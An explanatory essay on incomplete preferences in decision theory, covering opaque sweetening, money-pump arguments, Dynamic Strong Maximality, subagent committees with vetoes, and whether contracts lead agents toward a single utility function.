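A committee can prefer a gamble even when it knows it won't prefer the result. Philosophers call the standard example opaque sweetening. Suppose a committee must choose between two closed boxes. A fair coin has decided which box holds prize A and which holds prize B, and someone has slightly improved whichever prize is in the second box. In the table, each pair gives the utilities of the first and second members.

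| Box | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A = (4, 1) | B = (1, 4) | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Sweetened | B+ = (1.5, 4.5) | A+ = (4.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) |

Both members expect 3 from the sweetened box and 2.5 from the plain one, so the committee prefers the sweetened box. But if the coin landed heads, the first member would rather have the plain box, and if it landed tails, the second member would. A committee that knew the result would therefore have no preference between the boxes. If it started with the plain box and looked inside both before deciding, it would keep the plain box, so both members do better on average if nobody looks.

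Some philosophers think an agent in this position need not prefer the sweetened box. They appeal to Statewise Maximality, which permits an agent not to prefer one gamble to another if, whatever happens, it won't prefer the first gamble's result to the second's. The rival principle, Stochastic Dominance, requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first offers the same chances of better outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) defend Stochastic Dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, assuming for the sake of argument that preferential gaps are rational.

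One argument for Statewise Maximality is that an agent may defer to its better-informed future self. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the agent can't defer to its future self on every attitude. For example, one ticket might win A+ on heads and A on tails, while another wins A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent will prefer one of the tickets after the toss, but it should be indifferent between them beforehand. If it shouldn't copy its future self's lack of indifference, it needs a special reason to copy its future self's lack of preference.

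Another defence is that gambles matter only because of their final outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson accept this but think it favours the sweetened gamble. They imagine someone who can't choose between being a lawyer, which pays better, and being a poet, which is more fulfilling. The plain gamble gives law on heads and poetry on tails, while the sweetened one swaps them and adds a dollar to either salary. Both gambles offer the same chance of a fulfilling career, but the sweetened one offers more money on average. So every consideration that makes the outcomes worth having either favours the sweetened gamble or is neutral.

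Their positive argument uses transitivity and the sure-thing principle, under which an agent comparing two gambles ignores any case in which they give the same result. Suppose the agent prefers both an apple and an orange to poison in every respect. If a fair coin decides between an apple and poison, the agent shouldn't care which side gives the apple, and the same goes for an orange and poison. The argument then uses four gambles over three equally likely cases.

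| Gamble | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Apple | Orange | Poison |
| G2 | Poison | Orange | Apple |
| G3 | Orange | Poison | Apple |
| G4 | Orange | Apple | Poison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that a fruit and the poison have swapped places, so the agent is indifferent between adjacent gambles. By transitivity, it is indifferent between G1 and G4. These give the same result in case 3, so the agent can ignore that case and must be indifferent to swapping the apple and the orange between the other two, equally likely cases. Likewise, it should be indifferent between the plain box and a reversed box that holds B on heads and A on tails. The sweetened box is better than the reversed box whichever way the coin lands, so the agent should also prefer it to the plain box.

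Francis and Gustafsson argue that we can say how much better an apple is than poison, and how much better an orange is, without being able to compare apples with oranges, because the two improvements need not lie on a single scale. For the committee, if poison is worth (0, 0), prize A improves on it by (4, 1) and prize B by (1, 4), and neither pair is greater than the other. Anyone who rejects their conclusion must give up transitivity, the sure-thing principle or indifference to how the coin decides between fruit and poison. All three seem more secure than Statewise Maximality, and a committee whose members maximise expected utility with the same probabilities satisfies all three.

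### Are the members real?

Several readers of Wentworth's post objected that people who talk about subagents in the mind usually mean real parts, not just gaps in the mind's preferences. The theorems don't show that such parts exist. Dubra and colleagues prove that different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. For example, we could add a third member to the pizza committee that gets 1/2 from each topping. This member would accept every swap that the other two accept, so the committee's choices would stay the same. A program with no members could make the same choices by storing two numbers for each pizza and comparing them.

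Another objection is that the committee is consistent only because it requires unanimity. Suppose it accepted a swap whenever at least one member wanted it. A trader could offer a mushroom pizza in exchange for the committee's pepperoni pizza and a cent, and the mushroom lover would accept. The trader could then offer to swap back for another cent, and the pepperoni lover would accept. The committee would end up with its original pizza and two fewer cents, even though each member is consistent.

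Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, generalize the point. Their agent has "rational selves" that form coalitions, and it ranks one lottery at least as high as another if every coalition contains at least one self that does. If an agent's preferences satisfy independence and rank each lottery at least as high as itself, some set of coalitions will produce them, even if they leave some lotteries unranked or contain cycles. So saying that an agent consists of rational parts rules out very little until we know how the parts reach decisions. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, describe the same contrast for agents with several priors. Requiring every prior to agree makes preferences transitive but leaves gaps, while requiring only one to agree removes the gaps but can break transitivity.

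Wentworth agreed that the result depends mostly on how the members interact, but pointed out that unanimity can arise without a formal vote. For example, each trader in a market can refuse any trade that involves their own goods, and doesn't care what happens to anyone else's. In the comments on *Why Subagents?*, one reader suspected that parts of a brain decide by majority rather than unanimity. Another replied that the model requires agreement only among the parts strong enough to block a particular decision, but admitted that this used the idea loosely.

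Wentworth also gave a reason to expect real subagents in systems that evolve. If a system consists of utility-maximising parts with vetoes, a mutation that changes one part's utility function still leaves the whole free of circular preferences. He argued that in most other designs, a small change is likely to create circular preferences and waste resources. This is a conjecture about how evolution works, and testing it would require looking inside organisms or trained neural networks. Wentworth would bet that a complete scan of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating with each other rather than a single optimiser, though he expects neither picture to be complete.

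## Can an agent with incomplete preferences be led into a sure loss, and does planning prevent it?

An agent with preferential gaps can lose out if it makes each choice separately. To illustrate, the table gives the utilities of three options for the two members of a committee.

| Option | First member | Second member |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| A− | 3 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 4 |

A− is A with a fee that leaves each member one unit worse off, so the committee prefers A to A−. B is worse than both A and A− for the first member and better than both for the second, so the committee has a gap between B and each of them. Wentworth and Lorell (2023) point out in *Why Not Subagents?* that no utility function fits this pattern, just as none fits the pizza committee's choices.

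### Two ways to lose

In the single-souring pump, the committee starts with A. A trader will offer to swap A for B and, if the committee accepts, will then offer to swap B for A−. The committee knows all this in advance. If it may accept any swap unless it prefers what it already has, it may accept both swaps and end up with A−, which leaves each member one unit worse off than if the committee had refused the first swap. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson credits this pump to the philosopher Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997.

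The pump is non-forcing because the committee's preferences permit both swaps but require neither. If the committee decides each offer by a fair coin toss, it keeps A with probability 1/2, ends with B with probability 1/4 and ends with A− with probability 1/4. The trader may therefore end up giving B for A, which could be a bad deal for the trader.

A committee with vetoes would refuse B at once, because the swap would take the first member from 4 to 1. But the vetoes also make it miss a sure gain in the single-sweetening pump, where it starts with A− and the trader offers B, followed by A. Together, the two swaps would leave each member one unit better off. However, the first member vetoes B to avoid falling from 3 to 1. Even if the committee got B, the second member would veto A to avoid falling from 4 to 1, so the committee keeps A−.

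The gain is less clear if the trader might not make the second offer. Suppose the offer comes with probability q and the committee would accept it. Swapping A− for B then gives the first member an expected utility of 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q, and the second member 4 − 3q. If q is at least 2/3, the first member does at least as well by swapping as by keeping A−, so the committee prefers to swap. At lower probabilities the committee has a preferential gap between swapping and keeping A−, so keeping A− is not a mistake.

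### Remembering what was turned down

Thornley's remedy for the souring pump is for the agent never to choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, a committee that has given up A for B will refuse A−. It can still end up with either A or B, so it avoids the loss without having to rank A and B.

Thornley proves that the remedy doesn't make the agent act against its own preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z.

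1. The policy rules out Y only if the agent prefers X to Y.
2. Choosing Z instead would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred Y to Z.
3. In that case, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z.
4. Both remaining options would then be worse than X, and an agent that saw this coming would have kept X.

The argument extends to longer sequences. Whenever the policy rules out an option, it also rules out everything worse, so it never makes the agent take a worse option in place of a better one. It could fail only by ruling out every remaining option, which foresight prevents. An agent without foresight might give up A for B, and the trader might then withdraw B and leave only A− and something even worse. The policy would forbid both. But that loss would result from the agent's ignorance of the offers, and an agent with complete preferences could suffer it too.

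Taken literally, the policy doesn't help with the sweetening pump. A committee that starts with A− and refuses B has turned down only B, which it doesn't prefer to A−. To see its mistake, it has to compare whole plans before it starts and notice that swapping twice leads to A, which it prefers to A−.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson concludes instead from the souring pump that preferential gaps are themselves irrational. Three of his other arguments depend on this one, because his money pump for transitivity assumes completeness, his pump for independence assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes all three.

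He accepts that a non-forcing pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, so he looks for one in which the agent has to go along with every step. He first argues that giving up A at all in the souring pump is irrational.

1. Accepting both swaps is irrational, because the agent knowingly pays for something it could have kept for free.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
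3. Swapping B for A− is not irrational. A is no longer available by then, and what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still ahead.
4. So if the agent accepts both swaps, its mistake was to swap A for B.
5. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent actually goes on to do. So swapping A for B is irrational even if the agent then keeps B.

Under the resulting principle of precaution, an agent should not give up X for a later choice between a worse version of X and some Y that it doesn't prefer to that worse version. An agent that follows this principle keeps A and is safe from the souring pump. Gustafsson then uses the principle to build a forcing pump.

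Let A−− = (2, −1) be A after two fees, and let B− = (0, 3) be B after one. The agent starts with A and hears up to four offers, which stop as soon as it accepts one:

1. pay one fee and keep A, which amounts to A−
2. pay two fees and keep A, which amounts to A−−
3. swap A for B at no charge
4. swap A for B and pay one fee, which amounts to B−

The agent reasons backwards. It has a gap between A and B−, so it might accept the fourth offer. Declining the third offer therefore risks ending up with B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything it prefers to B. By the principle of precaution, it would accept the third offer. The second offer is then in effect a choice between A−− and B. This is another gap, so the agent might pay the two fees. Declining the first offer therefore risks ending up with A−− and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A−. So it pays one fee at the start,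 although it could have kept A for free by declining all four offers.

An agent with Thornley's policy pays nothing when given the same offers. If it declines the first offer, it won't accept the second, because A−− is worse than the A− it turned down. It may accept the third offer and take B. If it declines that too, it won't accept the fourth, because B− is worse than B. It ends up with A or B.

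The committee model supports another of Gustafsson's assumptions, that if a gap between two options survives a small worsening of one, it also survives a small worsening of the other. This is true of a committee with finitely many members if a small enough fee makes only a small difference to each member's utility. A gap between A and B means that some member strictly prefers A and another strictly prefers B, and a small enough fee on either option won't change either preference.

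### Should a choice depend only on what is ahead?

The disagreement is mainly about step 3, which relies on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, the rational status of an agent's options depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. Thornley's policy seems to violate it, because an agent that has turned down A must take B over A−, while an agent offered B and A− without any history may take either.

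Any agent with gaps in its preferences faces this tension if it wants both to be free to try B and never to end up with A−. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) gives a numerical version with two utility functions and three outcomes.

| Outcome | First function | Second function | Role in the souring pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 3 | −3 | B |
| r₂ | 1 | 1 | A− |
| r₃ | 2 | 2 | A |

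Suppose an option is acceptable if it comes out best on at least one of the functions. In the whole tree, only r₁ and r₃ are acceptable, but r₂ also becomes acceptable in the part of the tree without r₃. According to the paper, similar rules that work from a partial ranking of the options generally have the same problem.

Gustafsson's objection to letting the past count is that it treats a sunk cost as if it still mattered. Once the agent holds B, it can no longer have A, so the fact that it once could have had A is no reason to refuse A−. He considers several ways in which an agent might stick to a plan regardless:

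- It could act against its preferences, which he thinks is irrational at the moment of choice.
- It could change its preferences to suit the plan, but he thinks this concedes that something was wrong with the old ones.
- It could bind itself, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. But that is an extra option, which the original decision tree didn't contain.
- It could care about sticking to plans for its own sake. He replies that having once made a decision is not, by itself, a reason to carry it out.

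The approach closest to Thornley's is one that Gustafsson calls conservative, in which the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. He tests it on an agent that plans to keep A and has declined the first three of the four offers, so it must now choose between A and B−. The agent had not planned to take B− because B was available and better. Now that B is unavailable, that reason no longer applies, and Gustafsson sees nothing irrational about taking B−.

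This shows at most that the agent may abandon its plan, not that it will. Gustafsson notes that the conservative approach violates separability only if someone presents it as a requirement of rationality. An agent could regard B and A− as equally reasonable choices and still always keep B, just as a commuter with no preference between two routes may always take the same one. The coherence argument about AI concerns what advanced systems will do, and the forcing pump fails to support it because a system with this habit will not pay the fee.

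Gustafsson's own conclusion is about rationality, so a habit is not enough to refute it. Step 5 implies that an agent that is certain to keep B still acts irrationally when it gives up A. He accepts this and replies that his argument assumes nothing about what the agent expects to do. But it is hard to say what such an agent has done wrong, since it has moved from A to B, without preferring either, and stayed there.

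Step 2 is also open to doubt. *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses a counterexample, proposed by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which an agent is torn between two rankings, which are those of the committee's two members. The second member favours swapping A for B, and the first favours swapping B for A−, but neither favours doing both. So the combination may be at fault even though one of the rankings supports each swap. Gustafsson answers that the example treats each offer in isolation, and that a ban on the combination is useless unless it determines what the agent should do at some particular moment. Thornley's policy meets this condition because it requires the agent to refuse A−. Anyone who thinks that rationality requires this refusal must give up separability, so the argument returns to step 3.

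Other writers have also tried to separate what an agent prefers from what it may choose. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, describes someone who can't compare a scuba diving holiday with a safari and faces a sequence of choices between them. He concludes that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time, and that the link between preference and permission is less simple than most theories assume. *Choices without preferences* (2025) argues that a theory of rational choice with incomplete preferences helps explain behaviour that psychologists usually call anomalous, including sticking with the status quo and attending to sunk costs. When preferences leave a choice open, an agent has to settle it on some other basis, and it loses nothing by using its history.

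### Petersen's rule

Thornley's proposal for AI systems that would not resist being switched off relies on preferential gaps. Wentworth and Lorell objected that such gaps lead to dominated strategies. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) set out to refute this objection for decision trees in general. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it either, so that it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain. An agent with both properties is invulnerable.

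The proofs don't require fully transitive preferences. They use a weaker condition called Suzumura consistency, after the economist Kotaro Suzumura. Write X ≿ Y if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. The condition is:

if X₁ ≿ X₂, X₂ ≿ X₃, …, Xₙ₋₁ ≿ Xₙ, then it is not the case that Xₙ ≻ X₁.

In other words, a chain of rankings must not loop back on itself if any link is a strict preference. An agent's preferences meet this condition exactly when someone could fill in the gaps to make them complete and transitive.

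In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), Richard Bradley illustrates how Suzumura consistency differs from transitivity with the example of a teacher who knows only roughly how good three students are.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

If two students' ranges overlap in a subject, the teacher treats them as level in it. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and level with him in English, so the teacher ranks her higher. Carol is clearly better than Bob at maths and clearly worse in English, so the teacher ranks the two equal. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol, whereas Suzumura consistency only forbids ranking Carol at or above Ann.

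Now suppose the teacher must pick one student for a prize. The usual rule for incomplete preferences, maximality, permits any option to which the agent prefers nothing else available. It would permit Ann or Carol. Richard Bradley objects that this rejects Bob but accepts Carol, although the teacher ranks them equal. His alternative, strong maximality, works by elimination:

1. Strike out every option that is worse than some other option.
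2. Strike out every option that is equal to one already struck out, and repeat until nothing changes.
3. Choose any option that remains.

An option X in a set S is strongly maximal if no option in S is preferred to X or to any option connected to X by a chain of indifference within S. The teacher prefers Ann to Bob and is indifferent between Bob and Carol, so only Ann is strongly maximal. If Bob were not a candidate, the teacher could choose either Ann or Carol. Bradley proves that, for finitely many options, the rule always leaves at least one option exactly when the preferences are Suzumura consistent. If preferences are transitive, as a veto committee's are, the rule gives the same answers as ordinary maximality.

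Petersen adds a memory to this rule and calls the result Dynamic Strong Maximality. At any point in a decision tree, the agent may follow a plan if and only if:

- (a) the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
- (b) no other plan that meets condition (a) was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

In the souring pump, the plans leading to A and to B are acceptable at the start, but the plan leading to A− is not. Once the agent holds B, both B and A− meet condition (a), but condition (b) rules out A− because B was acceptable earlier and A− was not. Condition (b) only narrows the options that the agent's current preferences already permit, so it never requires the agent to act against those preferences. In the sweetening pump, comparing whole plans at the start rules out keeping A−.

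| Rule | Starts with A, then offers of B and A− | Starts with A−, then offers of B and A |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any swap unless it prefers what it has | A, B or A− | A, B or A− |
| Veto each swap separately | A | A− |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | A or B | A or B |

### Three kinds of planner

Whether the rule works could depend on how the agent plans, so Petersen considers the three standard methods separately.

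A naive chooser picks the best plan, takes one step and then chooses again, without asking whether it will stick to the plan. Looking ahead like this doesn't prevent a loss by itself. In the souring pump, a naive chooser that uses ordinary maximality may set out for B and then, considering only the options that remain, take A−. Petersen proves that under Dynamic Strong Maximality, a plan is acceptable at the start exactly when the rest of it remains acceptable at each point along the way. A naive chooser that uses this rule and knows the tree therefore ends up only with outcomes that were acceptable at the start.

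If the tree contains chance events, the proof needs more assumptions. The agent must value a plan by averaging over what it would do in each case, and its preferences between ways of continuing must not change. The probability of an event must also not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem violates this last condition. A reliable predictor puts $1 million in a glass box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money, will leave a further $1,000 on the table. At the start, planning to leave the $1,000 is worth $1 million, while planning to take it is worth only $1,000, because the box will be empty. But once the agent sees the full box, taking everything is worth $1,001,000, so a naive chooser abandons its plan. Incomplete preferences don't cause this failure, since an agent with complete preferences would do the same.

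A sophisticated chooser works backwards from the last choice, as the dean's job candidate did. This is harder when the agent's preferences leave a later choice open, because it can't predict what it will do. Rabinowicz suggested splitting the problem into one version for each option the agent might later choose, solving each version and comparing the solutions. In the souring pump, if the agent assumes that it would later take A−, it keeps A. If it assumes that it would keep B, it may choose A or B. The agent doesn't end up with A− in either version.

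Petersen shows that splitting is not always enough if the agent uses plain strong maximality. Suppose the teacher can either pay a small fee to award the prize to Carol today or wait and choose among all three students for free tomorrow. Only Ann would survive tomorrow's elimination, so a teacher who works backwards compares only Ann and Carol-with-a-fee today. If the teacher can't rank these, both are permissible, and the teacher may pay for an award that was available for free. The free award to Carol would have ruled out the paid one, but it had already been eliminated. This can't happen to a committee with transitive preferences, because any option it preferred to the free award would also beat the paid one.

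Dynamic Strong Maximality solves the problem by keeping the original comparison of all the plans, in which only Ann is acceptable. Petersen proves that, under this rule, a sophisticated chooser's plans remain acceptable from one point to the next, even if probabilities depend on what it plans to do later. This consistency doesn't guarantee a good result in Newcomb's problem. A sophisticated chooser that would take everything on seeing the full box can foresee this, so it never plans on getting the $1 million and ends up with $1,000.

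A resolute chooser picks a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would choose differently without the plan. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes it as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves, and notes that any such cooperation violates separability. A resolute chooser leaves the $1,000 and gets the $1 million. Petersen gives no separate proof for resolute choosers, because an agent that adopts an acceptable plan and never departs from it can't end up with a dominated plan. Gustafsson's objections to acting against one's preferences apply most strongly to resolute choice. They don't apply to the naive and sophisticated versions of Petersen's rule, which never require an agent to act against its preferences.

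Even if an agent doesn't plan, no trader can force it into a loss as long as its preferences are Suzumura consistent and it knows what each swap will bring. Forcing a loss would require a loop of rankings with at least one strict preference, which Suzumura consistency rules out. But the agent can still end up with a loss through choices its preferences allow but don't require, as in the souring pump.

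Wentworth suspected that using small decision trees means tacitly assuming that many other trades will never be on offer. Petersen replies that the proofs cover finite trees of any size or complexity. A later paper by Petersen, which PhilPeople lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*, looks for the most permissive rule of this kind for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. There is a separate dispute about whether an agent that plans this way has in effect completed its preferences.

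The proofs apply to the agent as a whole, but not to each of its members. Dynamic Strong Maximality permits a committee holding A− to swap it for B and stop there. The committee doesn't prefer A− to B, so it has lost nothing by its own standards, but its first member has gone from 3 to 1. If the first member had a veto, it would therefore agree to the swap only with a guarantee that the committee would go on to A. But once the committee held B, the second member would want to keep it.

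## Would the members of a committee agree to act on one utility function?

In 2019, Wentworth thought committees with vetoes could last. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later persuaded him that they would not, because the members could all do better by trading their vetoes away. A member that gives up its veto on one trade needs some assurance about the next one, which a contract can provide. *Why Not Subagents?* works out this argument for two people, David and John, who have to share a pizza.

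| Utility for | Sausage | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Cheese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| John | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. David likes anchovy best and John likes it least, so the committee has a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings. John would veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

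### The contract

Suppose one of these two situations will arise, each equally likely, and David and John have to decide in advance whether to keep their vetoes.

| Rule | Hold mushroom, offered anchovy | Hold anchovy, offered pepperoni | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | Mushroom | Anchovy | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both waive them | Anchovy | Pepperoni | 2.5 | 2 |

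The two members get anchovy half the time under either rule. If they waive their vetoes, they get pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half of the time, which they both prefer.

If the first situation has a chance of only 1/4, David would have to give way three times as often as John, and a full waiver would lower his expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a lottery. John waives his veto for certain, while a random draw at the signing gives David's waiver a 1/3 chance of holding. David then gives way with probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, the same as John. Compared with having no contract, this contract raises David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.75 and John's from 1.25 to 1.5.

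Both men gain from any lottery in which the chance that David's waiver holds is between 1/6 and 2/3. At 1/6 David gets the whole benefit, and at 2/3 John does, so they still have a reason to bargain over the exact chance.

Either result of the draw leaves the committee with preferences that a utility function can represent:

- If David's waiver holds, the committee ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Utilities of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit this ranking.
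- If it doesn't hold, the committee won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy, but it prefers both to mushroom. Utilities of 3 for sausage, 2 for pepperoni and anchovy, 1 for mushroom and 0 for cheese fit these preferences.

The second case relies on a loose standard. Wentworth and Lorell allow an agent to refuse swaps between options of equal utility, on the grounds that it may want a small payment for the trouble of trading. By this standard, even the committee in *Why Subagents?* had a utility function, one that gives pepperoni and mushroom equal utility. But David would still refuse to trade his anchovy pizza for a pepperoni pizza and a cent. Once the options include slightly better versions of each pizza, the gap in preferences matters again and the members need another contract.

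### Strong incompleteness

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some options A, B and C, the agent prefers B to A but has no preference between A and C or between B and C. Here A is mushroom, B is pepperoni and C is anchovy. They argue that when the list of options is finite, any agent with strongly incomplete preferences can gain by adopting some of the preferences it lacks, and any other agent already has a utility function.

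The first part generalises the pizza contract:

1. Give the agent a preference for C over A with probability p, and a preference for B over C with probability q.
2. Raising p makes the agent end up with C more often, and raising q makes it end up with C less often. Both effects are continuous.
3. Set p and q to 1. If the agent now ends up with C more often than it originally did, reduce p until the frequency of C is back where it started. If it ends up with C less often, reduce q instead.
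4. C is now as likely as before, but some of the probability of A has moved to B, which the agent prefers.

For the second part, suppose an agent's preferences are not strongly incomplete, and that options are in the same group if the agent has no preference between them. Suppose it prefers X to Y, and Z is in Y's group. It must have a preference between X and Z, since otherwise Y, X and Z would fit the definition of strong incompleteness. It can't prefer Z to X, because it would then prefer Z to Y as well. So it prefers X to everything in Y's group, and by the same reasoning it prefers everything in X's group to everything in Y's. The groups form a single ranking, and their positions in it can serve as utilities.

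Members with strongly incomplete preferences therefore have a reason to keep revising their contract until no strong incompleteness remains. But the contract only produces a ranking of pizzas. Utilities of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 give the same ranking as 40, 3, 2, 1 and 0, although an agent with the second set would take far greater risks for a sausage pizza. To become an expected utility maximiser, the committee would also have to agree on how to choose between gambles.

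### What the members need before they can sign

The argument depends on several conditions:

- **The members sign before they know which offers will come.** Once they hold a mushroom pizza and someone has offered anchovy, the waiver can only cost John utility.
- **Both kinds of offer are possible.** If nobody will ever offer anchovy for mushroom, David gets nothing in return for his waiver.
- **They have similar beliefs.** If John gives the first situation a chance of 1/2 and David gives it 1/10, no pair of waivers looks good to both, though Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might rescue the deal.
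- **Someone can enforce the contract.** John would like to take back his waiver as soon as it costs him something.
- **Bargaining doesn't break down.** David and John could fail to agree on a number between 1/6 and 2/3.
- **Contracts are cheap.** In the example with the lottery, each man gains 0.25, so a contract that costs either of them more than that is not worth signing.

The members might also care about the contracting itself. One reader asked whether they might prefer to keep the gaps in their joint preferences because they dislike the effort of coordinating or have views about how the lottery should work. A large enough dislike would cancel the gain from contracting. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assigns utilities only to pizzas.

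Wentworth and Lorell don't present their argument as fully rigorous, and they point out that David and John, oddly, think ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade. That could describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences come from a far-sighted designer, or from evolution or machine learning. If the members also think ahead while trading, each pizza's value to them must include what they could later exchange it for. Mushroom would gain value in a town full of vegetarians who want to get rid of sausage pizzas, and lose it as the time for trading ran out or if the vegetarians turned out to be rare. A fixed ranking of pizzas couldn't reflect these changes, so the contract would have to specify a policy for responding to them.

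### Is a contract better than a plan?

Thornley replied that the contract beats only a short-sighted veto rule, which compares each pizza offered only with the present one. Under the Caprice Rule, which he proposed, an agent rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence is at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one, and chooses freely among the rest. Like Petersen's rule, this lets an agent collect the sure gain without ranking every pair of options.

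The same idea can replace the contract in the first pizza example. Before the offer arrives, the committee has four plans:

| Plan | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 2 | 1.5 |
| Accept both | 2.5 | 2 |
| Accept only anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Only the first plan is worse for both men than some other plan, so an agent that compares plans can avoid it and still have no preference among the other three.

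Thornley also argued that an agent that foresees the offers can plan to avoid missing out, while one that doesn't won't know it has missed anything and so has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth objected that an agent can think about the future without knowing which trades will be available. Thornley answered that such an agent can treat each choice as a gamble over what might follow. The agent may have no preference between that gamble and what it already holds, as in the sweetening pump with an uncertain second offer, and then it makes no mistake by refusing to trade.

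In the remaining case, where the designer is far-sighted and the agent is short-sighted, completing the agent's preferences still doesn't always help. Thornley imagines two equally likely situations. In one, choosing A means missing a later chance to get A+. In the other, choosing B means missing a later chance to get B+. If the designer makes the agent always choose A, or always choose B, it still has a 1/2 chance of missing an improvement. If the first situation instead has a probability of 0.6, always choosing B reduces the chance of missing out to 0.4, but only an agent that looks ahead can reduce it to zero. Designers may also have reasons to leave the agent's preferences incomplete, as Thornley's proposal for AI systems that don't resist shutdown requires.

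His reply works best for an agent that has several utility functions but makes its decisions as one. David and John are separate people, and a plan to accept both offers won't stop John from using his veto when the anchovy arrives. They need a contract or some other reason to cooperate.

### Vetoes as a prisoner's dilemma

A forum post from June 2023 claims that agents with incomplete preferences generally forgo sure gains, and it compares the position of such an agent's members to a prisoner's dilemma. In the post's committee, one member prefers A to B and the other prefers B to A. The committee is equally likely to start with A and be offered B plus a dollar, or to start with B and be offered A plus a dollar. Suppose each member gets 10 from its favourite, 0 from the other option and 1 from the extra dollar. The table lists the first member's expected utility first.

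| | Second member waives its veto | Second member keeps its veto |
|---|---|---|
| First member waives its veto | 6, 6 | 0.5, 10.5 |
| First member keeps its veto | 10.5, 0.5 | 5, 5 |

Each member does better by keeping its veto, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both gave up their vetoes. According to the post, committee members will do this more often if they resemble or trust each other. Programs that can read each other's code might do this without outside enforcement, because each could check that the other would cooperate.

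A commenter replied that the claim holds only for agents that decide by veto. An agent may instead have gaps in its preferences because it lacks information or time to think, and such an agent can still swap A for B plus a dollar and then B for A plus a dollar. The commenter is right, since an agent that follows Thornley's rule has gaps and still collects the gain.

Another commenter questioned whether an agent should always want the gain. Before having children, a person might be equally happy with any of several possible children. Once one of them exists, the parent won't trade that child for a different one plus half a cent. An observer who considers only the original preferences would think the parent was turning down free money, but a contract that forced the trade would be a disaster by the parent's own standards.

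### Does a market act on one utility function?

Soares originally made his argument about markets. Suppose Alice and Bob both value peppers and mushrooms, and someone offers their market two trades. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice blocks the first trade and Bob blocks the second. If they accepted both, Bob would break even and Alice would gain two peppers, one of which she could give to Bob.

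Wentworth objected that this requires side payments at prices other than the market's. Soares thought that capable traders would fight to make such payments possible and could sometimes do without them. For example, suppose the market will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If Alice and Bob agree in advance to accept either offer, each expects to gain $499,999.50.

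Soares also thought that Wentworth was wrong to look for a market utility function over total goods alone. A market's preferences may also depend on who gets the peppers, so an observer who counts only the totals will think they depend on something hidden. But the traders' utility functions don't determine how to divide a gain, because utilities have no common unit, so Soares accepted that the traders would also need some shared idea of a fair division. He also accepted that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses. Wentworth's example was the human body, where the pancreas and the thalamus are unlikely to start bargaining over energy.

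In economics, whether a market has a representative agent depends largely on whether the market is complete, meaning that people can trade claims to money in every possible circumstance. Consider two farmers who both think rain and dry weather are equally likely. The first will have $80 if it rains and $20 if it doesn't, and the second will have the reverse. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to a farmer with twice as much money. If they can trade claims that pay out only in the rain or only in dry weather, each will end up with $50 in either case. If they can't, an extra dollar in the rain is worth about 25 cents of dry-weather money to the first farmer and about $4 to the second. If an outsider then offers them a rainy-day dollar in exchange for a dry-day dollar, the first will refuse and the second will accept.

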